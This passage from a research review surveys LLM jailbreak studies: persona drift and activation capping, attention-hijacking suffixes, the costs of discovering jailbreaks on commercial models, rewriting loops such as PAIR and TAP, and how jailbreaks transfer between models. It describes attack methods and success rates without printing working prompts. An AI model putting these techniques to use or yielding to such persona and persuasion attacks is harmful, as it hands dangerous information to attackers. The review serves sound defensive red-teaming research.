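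Refusal and character therefore seem to be at least partly separate inside a model. Arditi and colleagues likewise found, in preliminary tests, that removing the refusal direction left a model's personality largely unchanged. A model could reveal the ginger cake recipe while playing a retired baker with no scruples, or while keeping its usual polite character but no longer refusing.

In another experiment with Qwen3 32B, the model first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful question. The further the role had moved it from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Answers that started from the assistant end were very rarely harmful. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so the likelihood of harm also depends on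 which character replaces the default one.

A model can also drift along the axis when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, coding and editing kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures, questions about its own nature and requests to write in a particular author's voice moved it away. The effect of the writing requests may help explain why some fictional framings work, since a request for fiction can shift the model's character without naming one for it to play. The model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, not on its previous position.

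### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues used the axis to build a defence called activation capping. It sets a floor $\tau$ for the model's position along the axis and corrects any activation that falls below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of the activation $h$ along it. If the floor is 5 and a persona has pulled the position down to 3, the formula adds 2 in the direction of the assistant. If the position is already 5 or more, the formula changes nothing. They set the floor close to the assistant's average position and applied the formula at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

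Capping cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The reduction is relative, so if a model had given harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, a 60% cut would still leave 26% to 36%.

The researchers picked the layers and the floor by comparing many settings on these tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. None of the four benchmarks measures how well the model plays a harmless character, which is the ability capping seems most likely to damage. All the jailbreaks used personas, so the result doesn't show whether capping would stop a false claim of authority.

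A floor that works in English may not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the assistant axis of Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. Their English axis closely matched the one Lu and colleagues had found independently. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's default position was below the English floor, so capping at that floor would alter ordinary conversations. The change would be largest in languages with little text on the web.

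Yoo and colleagues also tested the AIM persona with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. The model gave clear, useful help with 51% of them. Steering towards the assistant end reduced this to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%. When steering away, an axis from the same language increased harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English one. The mismatch in direction therefore matters less than it first appears, and the position of the floor is probably the bigger problem. (No one checked the translations by hand.)

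### Computed suffixes and attention

Persona prompts seem to work partly by changing the character the model plays. Computed suffixes appear to exploit attention, the part of a model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B and repeated the most important tests on two other small models.

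The researchers first looked for the route by which a suffix affects the reply. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's message to show that the turn is over. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these markers, the jailbreak almost always failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally stopped it. Copying the attention output at the markers from successful attempts into failed ones made most of the failed ones succeed. The route is shallow, meaning that most of the effect reaches the last few tokens before the reply begins.

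They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the final marker. Successful suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, while the harmful request's own contribution almost disappeared in some layers. The suffixes that worked on the most requests contributed the most. Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with one suffix on one small Qwen model, where attention shifted from the request to the suffix and the refusal direction almost vanished.

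The comparison texts included a readable jailbreak, which didn't dominate the markers in this way. It told the model to cooperate and open with agreement rather than adopt a persona, so Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't directly test whether a long character description dominates them. If it doesn't, their defence would probably do little against personas, because it works by suppressing the suffix's unusual influence. Against suffixes, the defence at least halved the success rate with little loss of usefulness.

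Different jailbreak methods can still have the same effect inside the model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and found that those that transferred to other models tended to push activations strongly away from the refusal direction. In the earlier intervention experiments, vectors derived from persona jailbreaks stopped suffix jailbreaks and vice versa, which also suggests that both work by suppressing refusal. A suffix may do this by drowning out the request, and a persona by changing the character the model adopts to answer it.

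### Small, open models

All these measurements require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can make them only on open-weight models, and most use small ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly with models of 2 billion parameters, Kirch and colleagues with models of 3 to 8 billion, and both groups led by Ball with models of at most 14 billion. The assistant-axis experiments and those of Arditi and colleagues included models of up to about 70 billion. Several of the models, such as Vicuna and Llama 2, date from 2023, and Vicuna has a reputation for being easy to jailbreak.

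These findings may not apply to leading commercial models. Many of them write out long reasoning before they answer, so a measurement at the end of the prompt could miss a refusal that is determined partway through that reasoning. Their developers have also had years to train them against personas, which may have changed how far a character description moves them from the assistant end. The developers could check this because they have the weights, but everyone else can only send prompts and judge the replies.

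## Tests on commercial models: effort and reach

Measurements inside open models can't show how hard it is to jailbreak a current commercial product. Discovering a jailbreak and deploying it can take very different amounts of effort, since one person may work for days on a prompt that thousands of others can paste in seconds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, has drafted a scheme for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each jailbreak gets one score from zero to three for how easy it is to discover and another for how easy it is to deploy. The claim that plain-language jailbreaks need no optimisation is about how easy they are to discover.

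### Three ways to find a working prompt

An attacker can compute a suffix with gradients, have one model rewrite prompts for another, or write a prompt by hand.

| | Computing a suffix | Rewriting loop | Writing by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | An open-weight model to supply gradients, plus the target | An attacker model that won't refuse to help, usually a judge model, and the target | The target |
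| Equipment | Hardware to run the open-weight model | Paid access to the target, and hardware or paid access for the other models | A chat window |
| Skill | Programming and machine learning | Programming, or a ready-made toolkit | Command of language, and often experience |
| Size of the search | Many rounds of computation per suffix | Up to 24 or 96 prompts per request in one 2026 campaign | Two to three hours for one 2025 template |

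Prices are hardest to find for computed suffixes. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a large test by the non-profit FAR.AI, left out suffix searches and rewriting loops because of their cost. They say such a search is affordable for a handful of prompts but give no price. An attacker can spread the cost by reusing one suffix for many requests, but only if it works on the target. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that suffixes computed on Vicuna hardly ever worked on GPT-4o, so an attacker could pay for the whole search and get almost nothing from a closed model.

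In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) describes two rewriting loops, PAIR and TAP, that he ran at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). An open-weight model without refusals wrote the prompts for both. PAIR made up to 12 revisions in each of eight parallel runs, for a maximum of 96 prompts per request. TAP, which grows a tree of prompts and drops the weak ones, ran for three rounds. In each round, every surviving prompt produced three new versions, and at most four survived. If the search starts from a single prompt, that allows 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts per request.

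People who write jailbreaks by hand need fewer attempts but spend more of their own time. Shah and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a working persona took one to four hours to write. In September 2025 an independent researcher, who later published a redacted account, spent two to three hours turning a prompt from another project into a jailbreak template that worked reliably on one model. Checking that it worked on others took about three days.

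*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li et al., 2024) reported that skilled human attackers who used several messages did better than automated attacks. The extra messages may account for part of that advantage, since Cisco's automated attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded roughly nine times as often over several messages as in one, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

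"No optimisation" therefore means no gradients, no access to weights and no search program, though an attack may still take several attempts. Someone who reads a refusal, guesses what caused it and changes the story is also searching, but with a few well-chosen attempts instead of many mechanical ones.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues wanted to know how well existing techniques would work without a search that adapts to its target. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and built a toolkit to combine them. The toolkit picked 1,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, chose another 500 without tailoring them to any particular model.

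In July 2026 the researchers reported results for the flagship models of four companies. They tested the models through the companies' own APIs, so the results reflect any safeguard classifiers running there as well as the models' training.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical information that is dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose. In the other half, the user's aim was clearly harmful. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%). To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half went on to another 24, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full set.

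| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |

About one random combination in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500 combinations, 385 (77%) were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 must have been universal on both, though not necessarily in the same domain. None of them was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The same prompt can therefore unlock whole domains on two companies' products but not on two others.

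Recombining techniques by machine is a simple kind of search, because a program generates many candidates, tests them and keeps the ones that work. The jailbreaks it found are therefore, strictly speaking, optimised attacks, though the optimisation was basic. The expert's combinations are better evidence that a jailbreak needs no optimisation, because the expert specified them in advance and most of them worked on Grok 4.5 without being adapted to it. But the expert had learned from earlier attempts what tends to work, so a beginner shouldn't expect a 77% success rate.

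The 67 techniques include stories, role play and false claims of authority, but also ciphers and images, and the totals don't separate plain-language jailbreaks from the rest. The researchers mostly adapted published ideas, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of popular prompts. The results therefore don't show what happens when someone copies a famous prompt from a forum.

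GPT-5.4 mini judged the replies, scoring each for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, it counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than reported.

These misses could matter a lot in biology, where Timm and colleagues list no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The judge missed a third of the successes there. If it missed them evenly, even a prompt that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't have been that even, though, because universal jailbreaks still turned up in explosives, where the judge missed 27% of successes, and ten of the expert's combinations were universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Better protection probably explains much of the biology result, but the judge's misses make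 that protection look stronger than it is.

### What the prices mean

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the cost of the random search divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, so the whole search cost about $3,700. The search on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $5,000. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak can stop much sooner, but has to make sure it is reliable.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tests combinations one at a time. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, discards it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on about 100, stopping once a combination passes. Excluding biology, the expected cost ranged across domains from $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the eight-request check, it ranged from $719 to $954 on Grok and from $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini.

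The easiest domain to jailbreak differs between the two measures. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI gives an average of $24 for Grok 4.5's cyber domain and calls it the model's weakest. For the attacker who tests combinations one at a time, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where jailbreaks were found. The second measure gives less weight to near-copies and to prompts that only just pass, which may explain the difference.

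FAR.AI also claims in the announcement that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. This conflicts with its technical results, which include no universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5. Most jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, there were no successes to divide by. The published figure is a censored lower bound. "Censored" means that the search ended before it found a jailbreak, so we know only that finding one would cost more than a certain amount. The calculation uses a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If a share $p$ of combinations works, the chance that $n$ random ones all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

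$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose a customer tries 1,000 random wordings on the bakery's model and never gets the recipe. We can then be 95% confident that fewer than about three wordings in 1,000 work. At that rate, finding one would take about 333 attempts on average, so we can be equally confident that the expected number is at least that high. FAR.AI applies the same reasoning to its test costs and arrives at about $14,200.

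That bound depends heavily on how many combinations FAR.AI tested. If it had tested twice as many without success, the bound would have roughly doubled, even though the models would have been no safer. The bound is the same for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so it can't be used to tell which of these is hardest to break. It also assumes that an attacker picks at random from the same techniques, and someone with a new idea might need far less effort.

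The prices exclude the cost of building the toolkit and the expert's time. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, three hours of writing by hand would cost $150, which is within the range for Grok 4.5, so neither method is clearly cheaper on a weakly protected model. Automation has the advantage for producing hundreds of jailbreaks, but writing by hand is better when one is enough.

### One template on 23 models

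An independent researcher wrote a jailbreak template in 2025 and then tested it on 23 models from seven companies, without tuning it for individual models. The template combined techniques that others had already published, some of which don't use ordinary prose.

The test used 179 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The researcher sent each request with and without the template and, where possible, with the model's reasoning switched on and off. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the responses with the StrongREJECT rubric, and only a perfect score counted as a success.

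The template succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests to the nine most vulnerable models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and several models from DeepSeek and Google. It never succeeded on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5. The template made Opus 4.6 more cautious. The model answered 15 of the requests when asked directly, on the grounds that the information was already public, but answered none of them when the template was used.

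Reasoning had mixed effects:

| Model | Success rate, reasoning off or minimal | Success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 99% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17% | 30% |

In at least 86% of its written reasoning, Kimi K3 explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. The available summaries of the Gemini 2.5 models' reasoning suggest that these models accepted the request immediately and used the extra reasoning to write a more detailed answer. A model can use reasoning to notice a jailbreak only if it has learned to look for one.

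These figures come from one run, scored by one judge. A gap of a few percentage points is only a handful of requests and could disappear in a second run. Even a score of zero out of 179 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.7%, by the rule of three. The larger gaps are much too wide to be due to chance. A biologist who reviewed some of the answers from Gemini and Grok found instructions that were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but also extensive detail that someone could act on.

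The researcher also removed parts of the template one at a time. Five of the six parts affected the success rate on at least one model, but the parts that mattered differed between models. Removing one part lowered the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A mixed prompt may work on many products because a part that has no effect on one model is crucial against another. But removing a part also shortened the prompt, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the missing part.

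One template's failure shows little about how secure a product is. This template drew only one harmful answer from Grok 4.5, and it was only partly complete, yet FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on the same model. Grok's developer may have blocked this template, or prompts like it, while leaving many others unblocked.

### Rewriting loops against Claude models

Franco attacked Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from insults and misinformation to malware and child exploitation. The first round covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later round added Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Five judge models from different companies checked every apparent success, which counted only if at least four classified the response as harmful.

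| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| PAP (one persuasive rewrite) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (repeated revision) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| TAP (branching revision) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

(The PAIR runs covered only some of the subjects, and fewer for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8, so those two figures aren't directly comparable.)

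Old prompts rarely worked when reused, as the first row shows. It pools six methods, one of them DAN-style role play, with 7,826 attempts each. Together they produced 80 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if all of these came from the DAN-style prompts, role play would have succeeded in only 1.0% and 0.2% of attempts. Prose prompts still worked sometimes when a model wrote them for the particular request, as in the other three rows.

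PAP comes closest to an ordinary person's first attempt, because it rewrites the request once and never sees the target's reply. Its techniques include role play, hypotheticals and appeals to authority. On Fable 5.1, PAP succeeded on about one request in 13, almost as often as TAP, so TAP's search added very little. On Fable 5, PAP hardly ever worked.

Franco describes the successful jailbreaks as cheap to find, partly because they tend to come early. About half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 came in the first round. But TAP failed on the great majority of requests, and on those it ran through all its rounds, so an attacker with one particular request in mind would most likely have paid for the full search without success. If the limit of 24 prompts per request is right, TAP could have used up to about 480 prompts for each confirmed success on Fable 5. Franco also abandoned the PAIR tests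 of Fable 5.1 because of their cost.

These results are compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak on Fable 5. A loop that writes a new prompt for each request and succeeds on 5% of them is much less effective than a single template that succeeds on 75%. Many of Franco's requests were also milder than FAR.AI's. On cyber requests alone, TAP succeeded 0.6% of the time on Fable 5 and 11.4% of the time on Opus 4.8. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Opus 4.8 either, so a model can pass FAR.AI's test and still comply with a fair number of individual requests.

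Fable 5's low rates are partly due to empty responses, which it gave to 44% of prompts in the TAP and PAP tests, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. Franco recalculated the rates using only the prompts that each model answered. TAP then succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and slightly more often on Fable 5.1 (12.1%). PAP's rates still differed widely, at 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. He concludes that Fable 5 resists persuasion better than the other two, but that its advantage against TAP comes mostly from its empty responses.

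An empty response is still a failure for an attacker, though. The adjusted rates are also based on different prompts for each model, because each answered a different selection. The campaign didn't test whether Fable 5 also withholds replies to many harmless requests, which would make empty responses a poor defence.

Another weakness in the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is that a newer model wrote the prompts in the later round and may have been a better attacker. Franco argues that this wouldn't explain why Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety under TAP, and he considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Some judges were also stricter than others. Fable 5 had the lowest combined rate however many judges had to agree, but Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 only when at least three had to agree.

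### Newer models

There is less independent evidence about other models released since September 2026. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions, but this is its assessment of its own product.

The AI safety company Gray Swan has since launched a tracker that covers several newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker shows that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Its reported percentages are for prompt injection and cheating on tasks, so they aren't comparable with the jailbreak rates above.

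A security index published by F5, a company that sells AI security products, suggests that rankings can change quickly. In August, F5 (2026) reported that Fable 5 had entered the index at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In a later, undated table on F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* page, Grok 4.7 is third and Fable 5.1 is seventh. The fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 agrees with Franco's results, but the set of ranked models changes, so a model can fall in rank without becoming easier to jailbreak.

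### Whether developers get the security they pay for

FAR.AI concludes from the gap between the four companies that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." On this reading, differences in robustness now mostly reflect how much each developer has invested in safeguards. Timm and colleagues note that the best-protected models followed more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed classifiers against universal jailbreaks with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent that July. Both companies have described their methods publicly, so other developers could copy them.

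Other tests also suggest that this kind of work helps. Xander Davies, whose team has tested models with most of the leading developers, reports in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that every frontier model his team tested could still be jailbroken, but that dedicated engineering had made this much harder. In the 23-model test, the template succeeded on 99% of requests to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model without external filters. Meta's later Muse Spark 1.1 blocked all 179 requests with reasoning on.

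Filters don't explain all of the resistance. Claude Haiku 4.5 also resisted the template completely, but it never returned the empty responses that suggest a filter. Its training alone may have been enough, at least against this prompt.

None of these studies measured investment, so it is also hard to test as an explanation. FAR.AI knows which defences companies have announced and how their models performed, but not how much money or staff time each company spent. Google has ample resources, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakness is more likely to reflect priorities than a lack of means. If Franco's comparison is right, Fable 5.1 became easier to persuade than its predecessor, even though its developer is known for investing heavily in safeguards.

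The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that models are most robust where their developers have concentrated their efforts. FAR.AI tested the dangers that developers take most seriously and found no universal jailbreak on Opus 4.8. When Franco tried a wider range of subjects on the same model, TAP succeeded on 18.6% of child-safety requests. Even Grok 4.5, which did badly overall, had no universal jailbreak in biology. Researchers could test the narrower claim by following a single model as its developer adds protection in only one domain.

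Added protection also inconveniences users. In June 2026, export officials at the US Commerce Department restricted an Anthropic model for 18 days over a narrow jailbreak, according to F5. Anthropic objected that every deployed model has similar weaknesses. When access returned on July 1, the company had added a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests, but the classifier also flags some legitimate coding requests.

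An attacker who wants information that several models can provide needs to jailbreak only the easiest of them, so one developer's spending on safeguards can't protect the public from requests that a competitor's model will answer. In July 2026 that meant searching for a prompt that worked on Grok 4.5, however hard it would have been to find one for Fable 5. Stronger safeguards matter more when the protected model can do something that models that are easier to jailbreak can't, because the attacker can't use one of those instead.

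## Controlled studies of transfer between models

One handwritten template got harmful answers to most requests from nine commercial models but got no harmful answers from several others. Success on one model is therefore some evidence that a prompt will work on another. Tests of commercial products rarely show how strong that evidence is, because they report a success rate for each model without comparing the models prompt by prompt. Researchers have made that comparison mainly with open-weight models.

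### What a transfer rate leaves out

Suppose a tester tries 100 jailbreak prompts on the bakery's model, the source, and 40 of them get the recipe. She then tries the same 100 prompts on a rival bakery's model, the target, and 24 of the 40 that worked on the source also work there. The transfer rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

Whether 60% is impressive depends on how easily the rival's model gives up its recipes anyway.

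| | Well-protected rival | Poorly protected rival |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 prompts | 30 work (30%) | 60 work (60%) |
| The 40 that worked on the source | 24 work (60%) | 24 work (60%) |
| The 60 that failed on the source | 6 work (10%) | 36 work (60%) |

On the well-protected rival, a prompt that worked on the source is twice as likely to succeed as one picked at random. On the poorly protected rival, the source result is worthless, because the prompts that failed on the source do just as well. The gain from knowing the source result is

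$$\text{gain} = \frac{\Pr(\text{works on target}\mid\text{worked on source})}{\Pr(\text{works on target})}$$

which is 2 for the first rival and 1 for the second. A paper that reports only the 60% could be describing either of them.

Two models' results can also agree because of the requests rather than the jailbreak. If both models comply with mild requests and refuse the worst ones, whatever jailbreak is used, their results will match across a mixed set of prompts. In their 2025 study of suffixes, Ball and colleagues found that harmful requests do differ in this way, and were easier to jailbreak if their activations lay less along the model's refusal direction before a suffix was added.

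### Strength and similarity as predictors

Angell and colleagues used their repeated tests of 20 open-weight models to examine whether a prompt's strength on a source model predicts its success on a target model. They defined strength as the prompt's average score over ten responses, and success as a highest score of at least 0.5.

Their measure, the AUROC, avoids the problem with the raw transfer rate. It is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect prediction and 0.5 means none, regardless of how many prompts succeed on the target. In the bakery example, the source results would have an AUROC of about 0.79 for the well-protected rival and exactly 0.5 for the other.

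To explain why prediction works better for some pairs of models, the researchers measured how similarly the models represent text. They couldn't compare activations directly, because models differ in the length of their lists of numbers, so they compared neighbours instead. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activation at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 others with the closest activations. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of all such prompt-and-neighbour pairs in two models, their similarity is

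$$m = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

A similarity of 0.28 means the models share, on average, about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours. At 0.42 they share about 59. The prompts were harmless so that the measure wouldn't simply reflect similar refusals.

A jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target better when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similar representations seem sufficient but not necessary for transfer. The trend was more consistent among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with size. Six models are weak evidence for this, since they make only 15 distinct pairs and three of them are Llama models of the same size. The researchers also chose the layer that predicted transfer best,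 which may make the similarity measure look more predictive than it is.

These studies pooled results for personas, persuasion, encodings and computed suffixes, so the overall trend doesn't show whether transfer depends on similarity between models as much for personas as for suffixes.

### Making one model resemble another

Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more alike to separate the effect of similar representations from that of similar refusal training. They trained three "student" models to imitate the answers that a target model from another developer gave to harmless instructions. They mixed in the students' own refusals of harmful requests to preserve the students' safety training. The training data included none of the target's responses to harmful requests.

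Similarity rose in all three cases, for example from 0.28 to 0.42 when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated a larger Gemma model. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then did better on the target than before, for all three pairs and at every threshold for "strong". This held for both existing jailbreaks and new suffixes computed on the students.

Since the students learned nothing about the targets' refusals, overlapping refusal examples can't fully explain why jailbreaks transfer. This supports the shared-representations account described earlier. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should also rely on safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers.

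It is less clear whether similar representations caused the improvement in transfer. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but the gains in transfer didn't follow the same curve. The researchers suggest that measuring similarity at one layer misses part of a model's behaviour. Training may also have made the student harder to jailbreak, in which case fewer prompts would count as strong, and those few might work better on any target. Training the student on a third model's answers would test this, because it shouldn't improve transfer to the original target if similarity is the cause.

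### Models that differ only by chance

Models can resemble each other because they learned from the same text, had the same safety training or descend from the same base model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes using 150 small models of known ancestry.

The researchers started with 75 base models of one billion parameters each, which an earlier project had pre-trained on 25 different collections of text, three times per collection. The three runs on a collection differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the model's initial weights and the order in which it reads the text. They then gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples.

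Each of the 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A classifier called WildGuard labelled the responses as refusals or not, which gave every model a non-refusal rate for every prompt. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between these rates. Even identical models would disagree slightly with only 20 responses per prompt, so they corrected for this noise:

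$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities, which reflect how closely one half of a model's responses agrees with the other half. If both reliabilities were 0.95, a measured correlation of 0.76 would become 0.80.

| | Same base model, new order of safety examples | Same text, new pretraining run | Different text |
|---|---|---|---|
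| Correlation of non-refusal rates | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Prompts that get past one model at least 90% of the time and do the same on the other | 75% | 61% | 59% |
| Leads of 10–20 points between two templates that reverse on the other model | 2% | 25% | 27% |

For all 25 collections of text, pretraining a model again on the same collection changed which jailbreaks worked on it far more than switching to another collection did. This also held for one collection when the researchers used smaller models or other safety data. The pattern of weaknesses was so distinctive that 50 random prompts were usually enough to identify which of the 75 pretraining runs a model came from.

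When the researchers pre-trained a model twice more with its original seed, the three models had an average correlation of only 0.844 with one another, so the seed itself wasn't responsible for the differences. Parallel calculations on graphics chips vary slightly from run to run, and these variations seem to be enough to give a model different weak points.

The choice of text mattered most for how often jailbreaks worked. It accounted for about 49% of the variation in the models' average non-refusal rates, compared with 32% for the base model and 19% for the order of the safety examples.

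Part of the test used 91 templates written by people. The most effective template on one model was also the most effective on a model from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs. When the two models shared a base but saw the safety examples in a different order, the figure was 67%. Each template was tested with only 5 to 24 prompts, so chance could easily decide which of two similarly effective templates ranked first. This helps explain why models with the same base disagreed a third of the time. Near-ties don't explain all the disagreement between pretraining runs, because one template's lead of more than 20 points over another reversed in 9% of those comparisons, compared with only 0.05% when the base model was the same.

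Some templates are strong, and some requests easy, on nearly every model. When Chang and colleagues removed both effects, the gap in correlation between pairs with the same base model and other pairs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Separate runs thus agree fairly well on which templates are strong and which requests are easy, but much less on which template suits which request. For example, one model might give up the ginger cake recipe to the retired baker and the bread recipe to the false owner, while another does the reverse.

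These figures have two main weaknesses. They count any response that isn't a refusal, and WildGuard often missed refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which the researchers lowered to 28% after checking its labels. In a sample of 1,200 responses that two researchers labelled by hand, the gap between the two kinds of pair was smaller but remained. The models are also tiny by current standards, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the size of a commercial model, where every extra pretraining run would be very expensive. Commercial models from different companies also differ in design and safety training, so their results may well agree less than those of the models tested here.

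### Broad strength and exact rankings

Angell and colleagues found that strength on one model predicts success on another, while Chang and colleagues found that the best template usually changes. Both can be true, as some invented success rates show:

| Template | Bakery's model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Retired baker | 90% | 85% |
| Scene from a novel | 88% | 91% |
| False owner | 85% | 88% |
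| Flattery | 20% | 15% |
| Urgency | 10% | 12% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, but the retired baker, the most effective template on the bakery's model, is the least effective of the three strong templates on the rival's. Any of the three would still be a good choice for the rival's model.

The experiments on small models also showed that broadly effective prompts transfer. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from a different pretraining run on the same text. These prompts got past the second model about 93% as often as they got past the first. A random selection would have done far worse, since the average success rate for all the jailbreak prompts was 53% by the same judge. The result fits the mixture theorem's prediction about prompts that succeed by a wide margin.

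How jailbreaks rank on one model is weak evidence of how they rank on another, particularly where the gaps between them are small. Testers checking whether a model resists the jailbreaks that work best on another should try many of the top-ranked ones.

### Which methods generalise

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, compared 13 jailbreak methods. They first aimed each method at ten models and calculated how concentrated its successes were. If $\alpha_i$ is the method's success rate on model $i$, the index is

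$$\text{concentration} = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\right)^2$$

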